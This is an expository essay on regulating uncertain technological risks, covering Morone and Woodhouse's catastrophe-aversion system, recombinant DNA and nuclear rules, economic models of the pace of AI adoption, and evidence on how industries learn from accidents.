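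If feedback is unclear, a controlled pilot project may help. When a police force changes its patrols and crime falls, the economy or the weather may be responsible, so the force could try the new patrols in some districts and compare crime there with crime in other districts. When errors are catastrophic and there is no time to wait for feedback, people can practise beforehand, as airline pilots and air traffic controllers do in simulators. But they can practise only the emergencies that the simulator's designers thought of.

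### Five strategies and a rule for changing course

Morone and Woodhouse put together a "catastrophe-aversion system" from methods they had seen regulators use. Its first strategy is to protect against the worst consequences. The most drastic way is to ban the technology. Regulators can also limit its use, require backups so that a fault does not cause an accident, contain an accident that does happen, or reduce the injuries afterward. They thought that bans were usually impractical and that reducing injuries afterward was usually not enough, so regulators would need to combine several of these measures.

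The second strategy is to err on the side of caution when deciding how strong protections should be. For example, engineers might design a building for the worst accident they consider credible rather than the most likely one. The third strategy is to test the danger deliberately instead of waiting for experience to reveal it.

The fourth strategy is to learn from experience, which they thought regulators did least well. Regulators mostly waited for errors to emerge instead of arranging beforehand for somebody to notice and deal with them. Finally, regulators should set priorities. More than 60,000 chemicals were in commercial use in the United States, and scientists had adequately tested only about 2,000 of them to see whether they cause cancer. A government committee therefore picked a few each year that most needed testing.

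A rule connects the five strategies. Regulators start with strong precautions and investigate the danger, then tighten the precautions if it looks worse than they feared and relax them if it looks less serious. Unlike many versions of precaution, the rule includes a way for restrictions to end. It gives the direction of change but does not determine how much safety is enough, which Morone and Woodhouse regarded as a political judgement.

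None of Morone and Woodhouse's five cases followed the whole system. With the greenhouse effect, governments had skipped protection and gone straight to research. Research probably tripled between 1979 and 1985, but scientists still put the expected warming at 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius, a range too wide to help officials decide what to do. Morone and Woodhouse wanted researchers to concentrate on questions whose answers could change policy.

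### Recombinant DNA, step by step

Recombinant DNA research came closest to the full system. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, proposed inserting DNA from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals, into a common human gut bacterium. His colleagues worried that a laboratory worker might catch the altered bacterium and start an epidemic, and Berg cancelled the experiment. In 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked scientists to postpone the experiments that seemed most hazardous, and they did. A conference at Asilomar, California, drew up safety guidelines in February 1975. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded such research, issued a more detailed version in June 1976.

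The NIH prohibited six classes of experiment, though it could make exceptions for researchers who took sufficient precautions:

1. experiments with more than ten litres of culture
2. deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment
3. use of DNA from certain disease-causing organisms
4. use of DNA that carries instructions for making toxins harmful to vertebrates
5. creation of certain organisms that cause plant diseases
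6. transfer of drug resistance to organisms that cause disease

It sorted all other experiments by hazard and required stronger containment for the more dangerous ones. Physical containment used equipment such as air locks and air decontamination systems. Biological containment used host bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The usual host was *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain of a gut bacterium.

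Two different barriers are much safer than one if they fail independently. If a barrier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any laboratory in a given year, 100 laboratories with one barrier each would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one escape in ten years. Adding a second, independent barrier with the same failure rate would reduce that chance to about 0.1 per cent. Physical and biological containment are fairly close to independent, because a broken air lock does not make a weakened bacterium more likely to survive outside the laboratory.

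Scientists then investigated whether an altered organism could establish itself outside the laboratory, pass its new genes to other organisms, and cause harm. In four sets of studies, volunteers swallowed up to ten billion K-12 bacteria, all of which died within a few days. Over two years, researchers tested the stools of 64 people who worked with K-12 and never found it. Among almost 4,000 recorded laboratory infections, only two involved any type of *E. coli*, and neither spread to another person. These results had limits; for example, some strains could survive in people taking antibiotics.

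Researchers also deliberately tried to create a dangerous organism by putting a virus's DNA into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. Only one of thirteen combinations caused illness, and at a much lower rate than the virus alone would have. Most scientists found this reassuring, but critics replied that this one combination had shown a new route of infection. In other experiments, hamsters developed tumours only when researchers inserted two copies of a virus at the same time.

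The NIH relaxed its limits as these results came in. In 1978 it reduced the biological containment required for K-12 experiments to the lowest level, and in 1981 it exempted most of them from the guidelines. By spring 1982 it no longer prohibited any class of experiment. That year it considered abolishing the guidelines but decided to keep them.

Some critics suspected that scientists had united to avoid outside control. In 1977 members of Congress proposed sixteen bills to regulate the research, and the NIH was funding the same work it regulated. Morone and Woodhouse accept that self-interest probably played some part. But the Atomic Energy Commission also funded and regulated its field, and experts kept arguing about reactors. Morone and Woodhouse think the difference was that scientists could test claims about recombinant DNA by experiment.

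By the mid-1980s researchers had performed thousands of recombinant DNA experiments without any known harm to health. This is only weak evidence that containment worked, because the record would have been the same if the organisms had never been dangerous. It is better evidence that a regulator can impose limits quickly and then remove them. The last prohibitions ended within eight years of the 1974 request, though that was a long delay for scientists like Watson who had thought the dangers imaginary. Morone and Woodhouse admit that recombinant DNA was the easiest of their five problems because people could contain it and test it. Their best example is therefore little evidence of how the system would cope with a danger that people can neither contain nor test.

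### Why the rules for nuclear power tightened

Regulators took a similar approach to early nuclear reactors, relying on a strong building to contain the effects of even a serious accident. In the mid-1960s companies began building much larger reactors, and regulators could no longer be sure that the building would hold. They turned to preventing the core from melting, which meant foreseeing every chain of faults that could melt it. The requirements grew because there was always another chain to consider.

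Engineers could test parts of the problem. In the early 1950s they let water boil in small experimental reactors and found that the reactors stayed stable, contrary to people's fears. These tests led to a new type of power station. In July 1985 engineers cut off the coolant of a small reactor in Idaho to study the radioactive material it released. But melting down a full-sized reactor would have been dangerous, and it would have shown only one of the many ways a meltdown can happen.

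In 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a safety goal that some people hoped would settle when a reactor was safe enough. Under one part of the goal, a neighbour's risk of being killed in a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of their risk of being killed in any accident. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so for a reactor with 200 people living within a mile, the goal allowed 0.0005 × 0.001 × 200 = 0.0001 deaths a year, or one every 10,000 years. Even with a hundred reactors, it would take hundreds of years of operation to tell whether they met the goal. Engineers could instead add up the estimated probabilities of all the accidents they could think of, but the total would leave out any they had missed.

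This made it hard to relax the rules. Although an accident could show that they were too loose, a decade without one could not show that they were too strict. Morone and Woodhouse point out that to treat reactors as the NIH had treated bacteria, a government would have had to keep them small enough for a building to contain or allow them only in very remote places. Collingridge's preference for small units leads to much the same advice, but a government has to follow it before companies build large ones.

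### Rules designed to change

Governments have made several kinds of rule that provide for tightening or relaxing precautions. Petersen (2008), in *Dealing with Uncertain Technological Risks*, reports on a workshop in Edinburgh where seventeen specialists discussed "planned adaptation", also known as planned adaptive regulation. They presented it as a middle way between "worry and study", which can be too cautious, and "wait and react", which can allow too much harm. Under this approach, a regulator issues a rule now, schedules a review and collects the information the review will need. People who disagree about a danger may still agree on what information they need.

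The workshop's main example was the American standard for particulate matter, the fine soot and dust in air. The regulator is supposed to review the evidence every five years, and it paid for dedicated research that the National Academy of Sciences oversaw. In practice the reviews took place roughly every eight years, but few other rules get regular reviews at all.

Some participants at the workshop were sceptical because politicians have little reason to revise a rule before a crisis, people disagree about what counts as an improvement, and unelected officials gain power. Parson shares the last concern but still recommends adjustable controls for technologies not yet well understood. He would let regulators restrict some applications early, on weak evidence, if they could tighten or loosen the limits later.

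A regulator also needs both trials and monitoring to learn anything. Petersen records a deliberately crude comparison of policies on genetically modified crops, in which the United States was experimenting without monitoring and Europe was monitoring without experimenting. Lawsuits can make monitoring worse, because companies that fear being sued may hide what they know and settlements often require secrecy. They can also improve it, because lawyers for injured people look for evidence and can prompt new tests.

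Staged drug licensing applies the same idea to medicines. The European pilot, which began with small groups of patients, was one version. Another is accelerated approval in the United States, which lets the FDA approve a medicine for a serious disease on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then confirm that patients do better. Some companies took years longer than planned, and in 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require the confirming trial to be under way before approval.

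In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tries a new product on a limited number of customers under supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one for financial firms in 2016. A sandbox limits the damage and can produce quick feedback, but it is poor at finding rare harms. A product that seriously injures 1 customer in 1,000 has about a 37 per cent chance of injuring nobody in a trial of 1,000 people. If 10 million people then use it, it will injure about 10,000 of them. Counting the firms that go on to launch a product shows whether the sandbox helps firms, but regulators also need to measure whether it catches harmful products.

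Some AI developers have made voluntary commitments of a similar kind, promising stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability.

### Temporary limits and leaky containers

People who favour trial and error object that temporary limits tend to become permanent. Nuclear power gives this objection some support, as does the Delaney clause, which stayed in force while chemists became able to detect ever smaller traces of cancer-causing substances in food. The limits on recombinant DNA research are a clear counterexample, but the scientists who wanted to do the experiments could also run the tests that might justify lifting the limits. A limit is more likely to last when nobody who wants it lifted can produce the evidence needed.

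Temporary permissions can become permanent too, as the late drug trials show. A company can wait out a restriction that expires automatically, but it has a reason to finish its studies if its permission will expire. However, people may lose a useful product because a study ran late. An expiry date therefore works best when regulators match it to the time the research will take, and when somebody has already paid for the research.

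People who favour restriction object that containment may fail. The large reactors show that a barrier adequate at one scale may not be adequate at a larger one. Barriers also depend on people following the rules, and Morone and Woodhouse doubted whether anyone could enforce some of the NIH's guidelines for laboratory workers. More fundamentally, designers have to know roughly what they are containing. No one thought of containing chlorofluorocarbons, because they seemed harmless.

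Many products are also useful only outside the container. In 1984 federal judge John Sirica delayed an outdoor test of an engineered organism meant to protect crops from frost. Researchers can move in stages from a laboratory to a greenhouse and then to a single field, and stop if something goes wrong. But if a microbe can spread by itself, even a test in one small field may be impossible to undo, so a regulator has to use evidence from indoor tests to decide whether to allow it.

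## Is knowledge gained by waiting or by use?

A regulator who judges an engineered microbe by indoor tests assumes that people can learn enough about its dangers without releasing it. Wildavsky assumed that they mostly cannot, because people discover harms and their remedies through use. Economists have built models that isolate this disagreement. In these models, two people with the same values and the same estimates of a technology's benefits and dangers can still give opposite advice, because one expects knowledge to come with time and the other expects it to come with use.

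### The value of keeping an option open

The economic case for waiting comes from work on irreversible decisions by the French economist Claude Henry and by Arrow and Fisher (1974) in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument as a choice between preserving a piece of land and developing it, now or later. Development is permanent. The decision-maker does not yet know how much people will value the untouched land in future, but will know by the second decision.

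Suppose a government can dam a valley. The dam would bring a net benefit of 2 in the first period and 10 in the second. The untouched valley is worth nothing in the first period and, with equal chances, either 0 or 16 in the second. Building now is worth 2 + 10 = 12. Waiting is worth 13 on average, because the government will know the valley's value before it decides. It will build and get 10 if the valley is worth 0, and preserve the valley if it is worth 16. An analyst who replaces the valley's uncertain value with its average, 8, will wrongly recommend building now, reasoning that a government that waits would build in the second period anyway and get only 10.

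The difference between 13 and 10 is the option value. If *B* is the value of building later and *P* is the value of preserving, the option value is E[max(*B*, *P*)] − max(E[*B*], E[*P*]), where E means the average over possible outcomes. It is never negative, because a government can always ignore what it learns. It also does not depend on a dislike of risk. Fisher admitted that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, had used the averages instead.

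The argument depends on both learning and irreversibility. Fisher pointed out that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting. If nobody will know more about the valley next period, waiting is worth 10 and the government should build now.

### Does the prospect of learning always favour caution?

A dam is either built or not, but people can use more or less of a chemical or a fuel, and the harm often grows with the total. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked whether a society should use less of such a product now if it expects scientists to learn more about it than if it expects to learn nothing. In their model, people consume the product in two periods, and part of what they consume in the first remains in the environment. In the second period they suffer damage in proportion to the accumulated amount,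 but by then they know more from research about how severe it is likely to be.

The prospect of better information has two opposing effects on how much people sacrifice now. Better information will let them choose their later consumption more efficiently, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to sacrifice. But they will also consume a lot after good news and little after bad news, which makes their future more variable, and cautious people prepare for a variable future by cutting back early. The strength of the first effect depends on risk aversion, and that of the second on what economists call prudence, which is how much more people save when their future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues found that the prospect of learning justifies more caution now only if prudence is more than twice as large as risk aversion.

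For a utility function *v*, which gives the satisfaction from each level of consumption *x*, absolute risk aversion is −*v″*/*v′* and absolute prudence is −*v‴*/*v″*. In the family of functions that economists use most often, these equal γ/*x* and (γ + 1)/*x*, where γ measures relative risk aversion. Prudence is more than twice risk aversion only if γ is less than 1. A person whose γ is exactly 1 is indifferent to a gamble with equal chances of doubling or halving their consumption. Expecting to learn more should therefore make people more cautious only if they would accept this gamble. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100. Outside this family and its close relatives, they could guarantee the result only for risks that are small or have two possible outcomes.

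Irreversibility adds a further reason for restraint, but other effects can outweigh it. In one of their numerical examples, with γ at 0.5, the prospect of informative research cuts first-period consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 if people cannot remove the product from the environment. With γ at 2, the effects conflict, and better information can raise or lower consumption. Precaution can be irreversible too. Charles Kolstad, another economist, pointed out that a society that buys pollution-control equipment cannot get its money back if it then learns that the damage is low.

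Gollier and Treich later concluded that the advice to keep more flexibility when uncertainty is greater has a weak economic basis. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* partly defends this advice. It finds that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to release an organism that spreads by itself, and less certain for a product whose use people can adjust gradually.

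### One technology, three answers

In these models of precaution, information arrives whether or not anyone uses the product. Economists have also studied information that comes only from going ahead. Pindyck's *Investments of Uncertain Cost* applies the distinction to nuclear power stations of the 1980s. A company could find out how much work and material a station needed only by building it, but the prices of labour and materials would change whatever the company did. The company had a reason to start if it was unsure how much work was needed, and a reason to wait if it was unsure about prices.

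The same distinction can reverse the best decision about a dangerous technology. Suppose that full use of a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is harmful, in which case it causes a one-off loss proportional to the scale of use, so 80 at full use and 8 at one-tenth. Full use from the start is worth 20 − 16 = 4 on average.

If waiting one period reveals the truth, society gives up the first period's benefit of 10 and then uses the technology only if it is safe. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, twice as much as full use now.

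If people can learn whether a technology is safe only by using it, a society that waits knows no more in the second period than it did in the first. It still faces a benefit of 10 against an expected loss of 16, so it never starts, and waiting is worth nothing. A trial at one-tenth scale yields a benefit of 1 and an expected loss of 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. It also allows full use in the second period if the technology proves safe, which adds an expected benefit of 8. The total is 7.4, assuming that people abandon a technology that proves harmful.

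If any release triggers the whole loss of 80, a small trial loses its advantage. It is worth 1 + 10 − 16 = −5, because society runs the entire risk for a tenth of the first-period benefit. (People go on to full use in the second period whatever happens, since any loss has already occurred.)

| | Full use now | Wait one period | One-tenth trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting reveals the truth | 4 | 8 | 7.4 |
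| Only use reveals the truth, and the loss depends on scale | 4 | 0 | 7.4 |
| Only use reveals the truth, and any release triggers the whole loss | 4 | 0 | −5 |

In the last row, full use has the best average, but few people would recommend it if the loss meant ruin.

The example assumes that tests and trials are perfect. If tests during the waiting period miss some harmful technologies, each one missed causes society a net loss of 70 (a loss of 80 minus a benefit of 10). Waiting is then better than full use now only if the tests catch more than about 71 per cent of harmful technologies, and better than a small trial that reveals everything only if they catch more than about 96 per cent.

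But small trials miss harms too. Suppose the chance of noticing a harm equals the trial's share of full-scale use. A trial at one-tenth scale would then miss nine in ten harmful technologies. If it found no harm, the chance that the technology is harmful would fall only from 20 to about 18 per cent, but it must be below 12.5 per cent for expansion to be worthwhile. A trial that found no harm would justify expansion only if it ran at more than about 43 per cent of full scale. Small trials are therefore most useful when a harm shows clearly in a few cases, as when a machine overheats.

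### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) asked how quickly an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI. In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". If that happens, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capabilities, and some sectors cannot switch back. Their example is schools that cannot stop using language models even after it becomes clear that students are learning less.

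Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that this learning happens at the same speed no matter how many sectors use the technology. They defend the assumption as a simplification and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

For each sector, a planner who cares about the whole society weighs what the technology would add now against the expected loss if a disaster struck and the sector could not switch back. The least dangerous sectors should adopt first, and the others should follow as disaster comes to seem less likely. In their illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They assume that a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years on average to arrive,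 causes damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and leaves half of the sectors using the technology unable to switch back. They also assume that the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent.

After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one will ever come has fallen to about 8 per cent. Even so, the formula implies that only about 3 per cent of sectors will have adopted the technology by then, rising to 29 per cent after 30 years and 78 per cent after 40.

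If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement favours slower adoption in this model because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the next few years, so a short delay loses a smaller share of the total value. If the damage would be less than what the technology produces, faster improvement favours faster adoption instead.

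Private firms bear only part of the damage, so they adopt the technology too early and possibly in the wrong order across sectors. A social media company, for instance, could profit from AI-generated disinformation even if it were disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with a tax that differs between sectors. If that is impractical, they would keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although it is a temporary ban in some sectors rather than a supervised trial.

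### Gans's case for learning by doing

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans responds to an earlier version of Acemoglu and Lensman's paper. He calls their assumption "lab learning" and compares it with "learning by doing". In his model, a planner chooses how widely people use AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the scale of use, so nobody learns anything if AI is not used, and full use is certain to show whether it is harmful.

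Suppose that full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if AI is harmful, also does damage of 4 in each. The planner gives the second period 90 per cent of the weight of the first. If the chance of harm is 26 per cent, the expected damage is 1.04, slightly more than the benefit, so a planner who could not learn would never allow AI. A planner who learns by doing can find out whether AI is harmful only by allowing its use, and should allow full use at once if people can stop using it later. This loses 0.04 on average in the first period, but gives a 74 per cent chance of finding that AI is safe and gaining another 1 in the second period. That chance is worth about 0.67 today.

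If adoption cannot be reversed, Gans's argument implies that the same planner should instead allow AI at about 47 per cent of full scale. If the chance of harm is only 20 per cent, so that AI looks worthwhile from the start, the planner should reduce first-period use from full scale to about 69 per cent. The prospect of learning therefore leads a pessimistic planner to allow more first-period use and an optimistic one to allow less. The table gives Gans's general results, comparing first-period adoption with what a planner who expected to learn nothing would choose.

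| | People can reverse adoption | Nobody can reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower if AI looks worthwhile; faster if it does not, unless harm is too likely |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower if AI looks worthwhile; otherwise no change |

The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. If adoption is irreversible and AI looks worthwhile, both kinds of learning are reasons to go more slowly. The papers conflict most clearly over uses that people could stop if they went badly.

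Whether regulators can learn about a harm from tests or only from use depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory evidence is useful when a product behaves much the same outside the laboratory, as many medicines and building materials do, and less useful when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A chatbot may discourage students by making assessment harder, but over several years it may also give them new ways to learn, which a short test would miss. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, adds misinformation and the replacement of workers to the harms that are hard to assess without real use. But testers can find out whether a model helps people make a poison without releasing the model to the public. A government could therefore reasonably demand tests for some harms of a single AI system while learning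 about others from use.

In their published article, Acemoglu and Lensman thank Gans for his comments and accept that early adoption might teach people about misuse or safe use. They also note that it might increase the risk, and they leave experiments in a few sectors to future work.

In Gans's model, the best choice when adoption is reversible is always full use or none. This artificial result arises because benefits, expected damage and the chance of discovery all rise in proportion to scale. Yet in his Project Syndicate article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he recommends more small-scale experiments to find harms while it is still possible to limit the damage. This is close to intelligent trial and error and is probably better advice than the model's all-or-nothing choice, but it requires small experiments to reveal more than they do in his model.

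Gans also found that, for reversible uses, preparing to repair damage weakens the case for early adoption as a way of learning. Early discovery is valuable because it lets people avoid harm, and good preparation leaves less harm to avoid. Wildavsky treated trial and error and the capacity to recover as complementary. They can still be, because preparation makes trials less dangerous, but it also makes their lessons less valuable.

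Economists are still working on the problem. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) cites both papers, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers the pacing of AI when nobody knows how productive safety work will be. The case for waiting depends partly on that productivity, because a delay is worth much less if safety researchers achieve little during it.

### Making firms pay for their errors

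Planners choose the pace in these models, but in practice firms make most of the decisions. A government can regulate firms' precautions or rely on liability. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared the two in "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984) and identified four considerations for choosing between them.

1. **Who knows more about the risk.** A firm usually knows more than a regulator about its own product and what precautions would cost. Liability lets it use that knowledge, while a poorly informed regulator may set a standard that is too strict or too lax. But a regulator may know more when the danger takes expensive research to understand.
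2. **Whether the firm can pay.** A firm has less reason to avoid damage that it could never pay for.
3. **Whether anyone is likely to sue.** Victims may not sue if the harm is spread thinly, appears after many years or is hard to trace to one firm.
4. **Administrative cost.** Courts deal only with cases in which somebody has been hurt, whereas regulators also have to supervise firms that would never have hurt anyone.

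Shavell thought that firms' better knowledge of their own risks and the lower administrative costs of liability generally favour liability, while the chance that a firm can't pay for all the harm it causes, or is never sued for it, favours regulation. The usual case for liability is weaker for new technologies, because the firm may know little more about the danger than the regulator does.

A firm's ability to pay matters most for large accidents. Suppose a firm with assets of $20 million runs a process that has a 1 per cent chance of doing $500 million of damage, and that $1 million of equipment would remove the danger. The expected damage is $5 million, so the firm ought to buy the equipment. But the firm can lose no more than its $20 million, so its expected loss is $200,000, and it saves money by leaving the danger in place. Only a firm with more than $100 million to lose would save money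 by buying the equipment. The $20 million firm might still take excellent care to prevent accidents that cost $10 million, which it would have to pay for in full.

Limited assets can also make a firm skip a useful trial. In the earlier example where only use reveals the truth, a one-tenth trial is worth 7.4 to society and full use is worth 4. For a firm that collects all the benefits but has only 30 to lose, full use is worth 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 14, while the trial is still worth 7.4 because the firm could pay for the smaller damage. The firm will therefore go straight to full use. A firm would prefer the trial only if it had more than 63 to lose.

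Courts can raise damages to partly correct for a firm's low chance of being sued. If only half of the victims sue, awarding them twice their losses gives the firm the right incentive. This does not help when the firm cannot pay even the original sum. A government can require firms to carry insurance, but this works only if the policy covers the possible damage and the insurer can check how careful the firm is.

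Shavell thought that governments could combine regulation and liability. A regulator can set a minimum standard for all firms, and liability can encourage more care from firms whose activities are unusually dangerous. The best combination depends partly on the size of the possible harm. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, likewise finds that the best way to regulate depends on how large the potential harm is compared with the technology's benefits.

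### What the models leave out

The planners in these models know what might go wrong and can put a probability on it, which nobody could have done for ozone loss when chlorofluorocarbons were new. A model can represent the chance of unknown harm with a single number, but that number will be largely a guess. Small changes in the guess can matter. In Gans's model, a 20 versus a 26 per cent chance of harm separates the optimist from the pessimist.

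Acemoglu and Lensman also treat each uneventful year as evidence of safety. This is reasonable for a danger that could appear at any time, but misleading for a disease that takes decades to develop. A delay also produces knowledge only if somebody pays for research in the meantime and researchers have access to the technology.

For AI, researchers' access to a system also depends on what a government delays. Both papers are about adoption, but the 2023 open letter that Gans quotes asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. If a government delays only the sale of a finished system, researchers still have it to test, but if it prevents anyone from building the system, they have to learn from weaker ones, which may not have the same faults.

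Gans acknowledges that his model, which has a single planner, leaves out other countries. If every country can learn from one country's experience with AI, each has a reason to let others take the risk, and the world may learn too slowly. Competition can have the opposite effect when countries fear falling behind. He also leaves out the concentration of economic and political power, and doubts that laboratory tests or market experience would do much to resolve it. Such power could affect whether adoption can be reversed, since firms that profit from a harmful product can lobby to keep it on sale.

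Finally, a discovery in these models immediately reaches the person who can act on it. In a company, an engineer who notices a fault may have to persuade a manager whose bonus depends on the product, and the company may prefer not to tell its regulator or its competitors.

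## How well industries have learned from accidents

Airlines are the usual example of an industry in which news of a fault reaches the people who can fix it. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) gives accident rates for a dozen large American carriers. The rate at American Airlines fell from 24.8 accidents per million departures in the late 1950s to 3.8 in the early 1980s, and the rate at Alaska Airlines fell from 95.5 to 3.3. These figures include any event that seriously injured someone or badly damaged an aircraft. Fatal accidents were much rarer, at about one in three million flights. The improvement has continued. After a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009, no crash of a US passenger airliner killed more than one person until January 2025, when a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67.

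Flying became safer, but learning from accidents may not have been the reason. Over the same decades, jets replaced piston engines, and radar, weather forecasting and regulation all improved. To separate learning from these other causes, researchers have looked at whether firms that had more failures, or different kinds of failure, did better afterward.

### What the comparisons found

Haunschild and Sullivan studied 1,346 accidents and lesser incidents at 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997. After allowing for differences such as size, age and profits, they found that each additional recent event was associated with a fall of about 0.04 events per 100,000 departures, only 1 per cent of the average rate. Variety in the causes of events had a much stronger association. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within single events was associated with a 22 per cent fall from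 the average rate, and the same increase across an airline's events with a 41 per cent fall.

One executive's story suggests why variety helped. A pilot at his airline took off without de-icing the plane, and within a year a maintenance crew forgot to replace some engine covers. After either accident alone, the airline might have blamed the individual. Because the two had so little in common, managers looked further and realised that pressure to leave on time had hurried both the pilot and the crew. Variety mostly helped airlines that flew few types of aircraft, while those with mixed fleets improved along with the industry as a whole.

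*These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen 2009) examined US coal mines. Madsen's university, BYU, reports that he had data on 20,864 mines from 1983 to 2006, with 938 fatal accidents. A fatal accident reduced the chance of another at the same mine by about 85 per cent for two years. That estimate may depend on very few events. An average mine has a fatal accident once in 250 years, so 938 accidents at average mines should be followed by only seven or eight more at the same mines within two years. The real number was probably higher, because mines that have had one accident are likely to be larger or more dangerous than average.

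Each fatal accident also reduced the risk at other American mines by 2.5 to 3 per cent. The sample averaged about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5 per cent reduction would prevent about one a year, far more than anyone could prevent at a single mine.

*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) covered more than 4,600 orbital rocket launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, they still retained an estimated 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures, compared with 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes.

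Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, analysed accident costs at the largest US freight railways from 1975 to 2001. They found that a railway benefited more from its own experience when its accident rate was close to its target, and more from the experience of other railways when the rate was well above or below it.

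### Learning in random numbers

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) tested a common statistical method that estimates how the chance of failure depends on the running totals of past successes and failures. They applied it to simulated data in which every attempt had the same 1 per cent chance of failing, so no learning took place. The results usually indicated that failures had improved later performance.

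This happens because successes accumulate between one failure and the next, and every run of successes ends in a failure. The method therefore makes it look as though successes gradually make failure more likely and each failure makes the next attempts safer.

Bennett and Snyder then studied American liver transplants, counting a patient's death within a day of surgery as a failure. Under the usual method, hospitals appeared to learn from these deaths, but the effect was about twice as large when the researchers replaced the real deaths with random ones. When they used a method based only on recent operations, they found no sign of learning. If anything, a death made another at the hospital's next transplant more likely, by 0.74 percentage points on a base of about 1 per cent.

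Bennett and Snyder list the airline, railway and rocket studies among those that used the suspect method or something close to it, but they do not claim that those results are wrong. Haunschild and Sullivan's results are probably less vulnerable than the others because they counted accidents over only the previous three years, which is similar to the remedy that Bennett and Snyder recommend. Zenger (2026), in *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, reports that the judges who gave Bennett and Snyder's paper a prize thought close studies of individual organisations were more informative than uncorrected statistics. Those studies are mostly discouraging. In one, hospitals failed to learn from the problems that nurses dealt with every day.

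### Reactors after Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island began when a relief valve in the cooling system stuck open. *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* describes how operators misread the situation and made it worse, and how part of the core melted. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, sensors showed after about half an hour that the water leaving the core was hotter than 700°F, the top of their range, but the operators assumed the instruments had failed. The accident was an expensive warning to the industry, but it injured almost nobody and released very little radiation. Morone and Woodhouse put the average dose to people within fifty miles at less than 1 per cent of what they receive from natural sources in a year.

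No similar meltdown followed Three Mile Island in the United States, so researchers could not measure learning by counting meltdowns. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) instead estimated the chance that a running reactor would shut down unexpectedly. Most unplanned shutdowns begin with a "scram", an emergency stop that puts extreme stress on equipment and so raises the risk of a serious accident. The estimated chance of an unplanned shutdown fell after Three Mile Island, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was leading an effort to improve safety. This is a good sign, but it is only indirect evidence about the risk of a meltdown.

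It is also hard to say whether the industry or its regulator did the learning, because the regulator forced changes on plants that had never had a serious accident. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the accident as a natural experiment in stricter regulation, since the commission's demands increased suddenly and permanently. The average refuelling shutdown lengthened from 8 weeks to more than 14, which gave staff more time for maintenance but also meant a large loss of electricity.

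### A century of pesticides

In Morone and Woodhouse's account, trial and error worked better for pesticides than they had expected, though slowly. The table gives approximate times from first use to correction.

| Harm | First signs | Correction | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead bees | Beekeepers complained soon after farmers began spraying in the 1870s | By the 1890s, advisers told farmers to wait until trees had finished blossoming | 20 years |
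| Arsenic on fruit | A warning about slow poisoning appeared in 1887 | Growers reduced residues on exported fruit after British protests in 1925–26 | 50 years |
| Arsenic in soil | Some farmers and experts gave warnings from the 1860s onward | Newer insecticides replaced most arsenic sprays in the 1940s | 80 years, and some soils are still contaminated |
| DDT in wildlife | Rachel Carson publicised the damage in *Silent Spring* (1962) | The US government banned most uses in 1972 | Nearly 30 years |
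| Insects resistant to DDT | Swedish houseflies were resistant by 1946, two years after its introduction there | Farmers switched to other insecticides, and insects became resistant to many of those too | No lasting correction |

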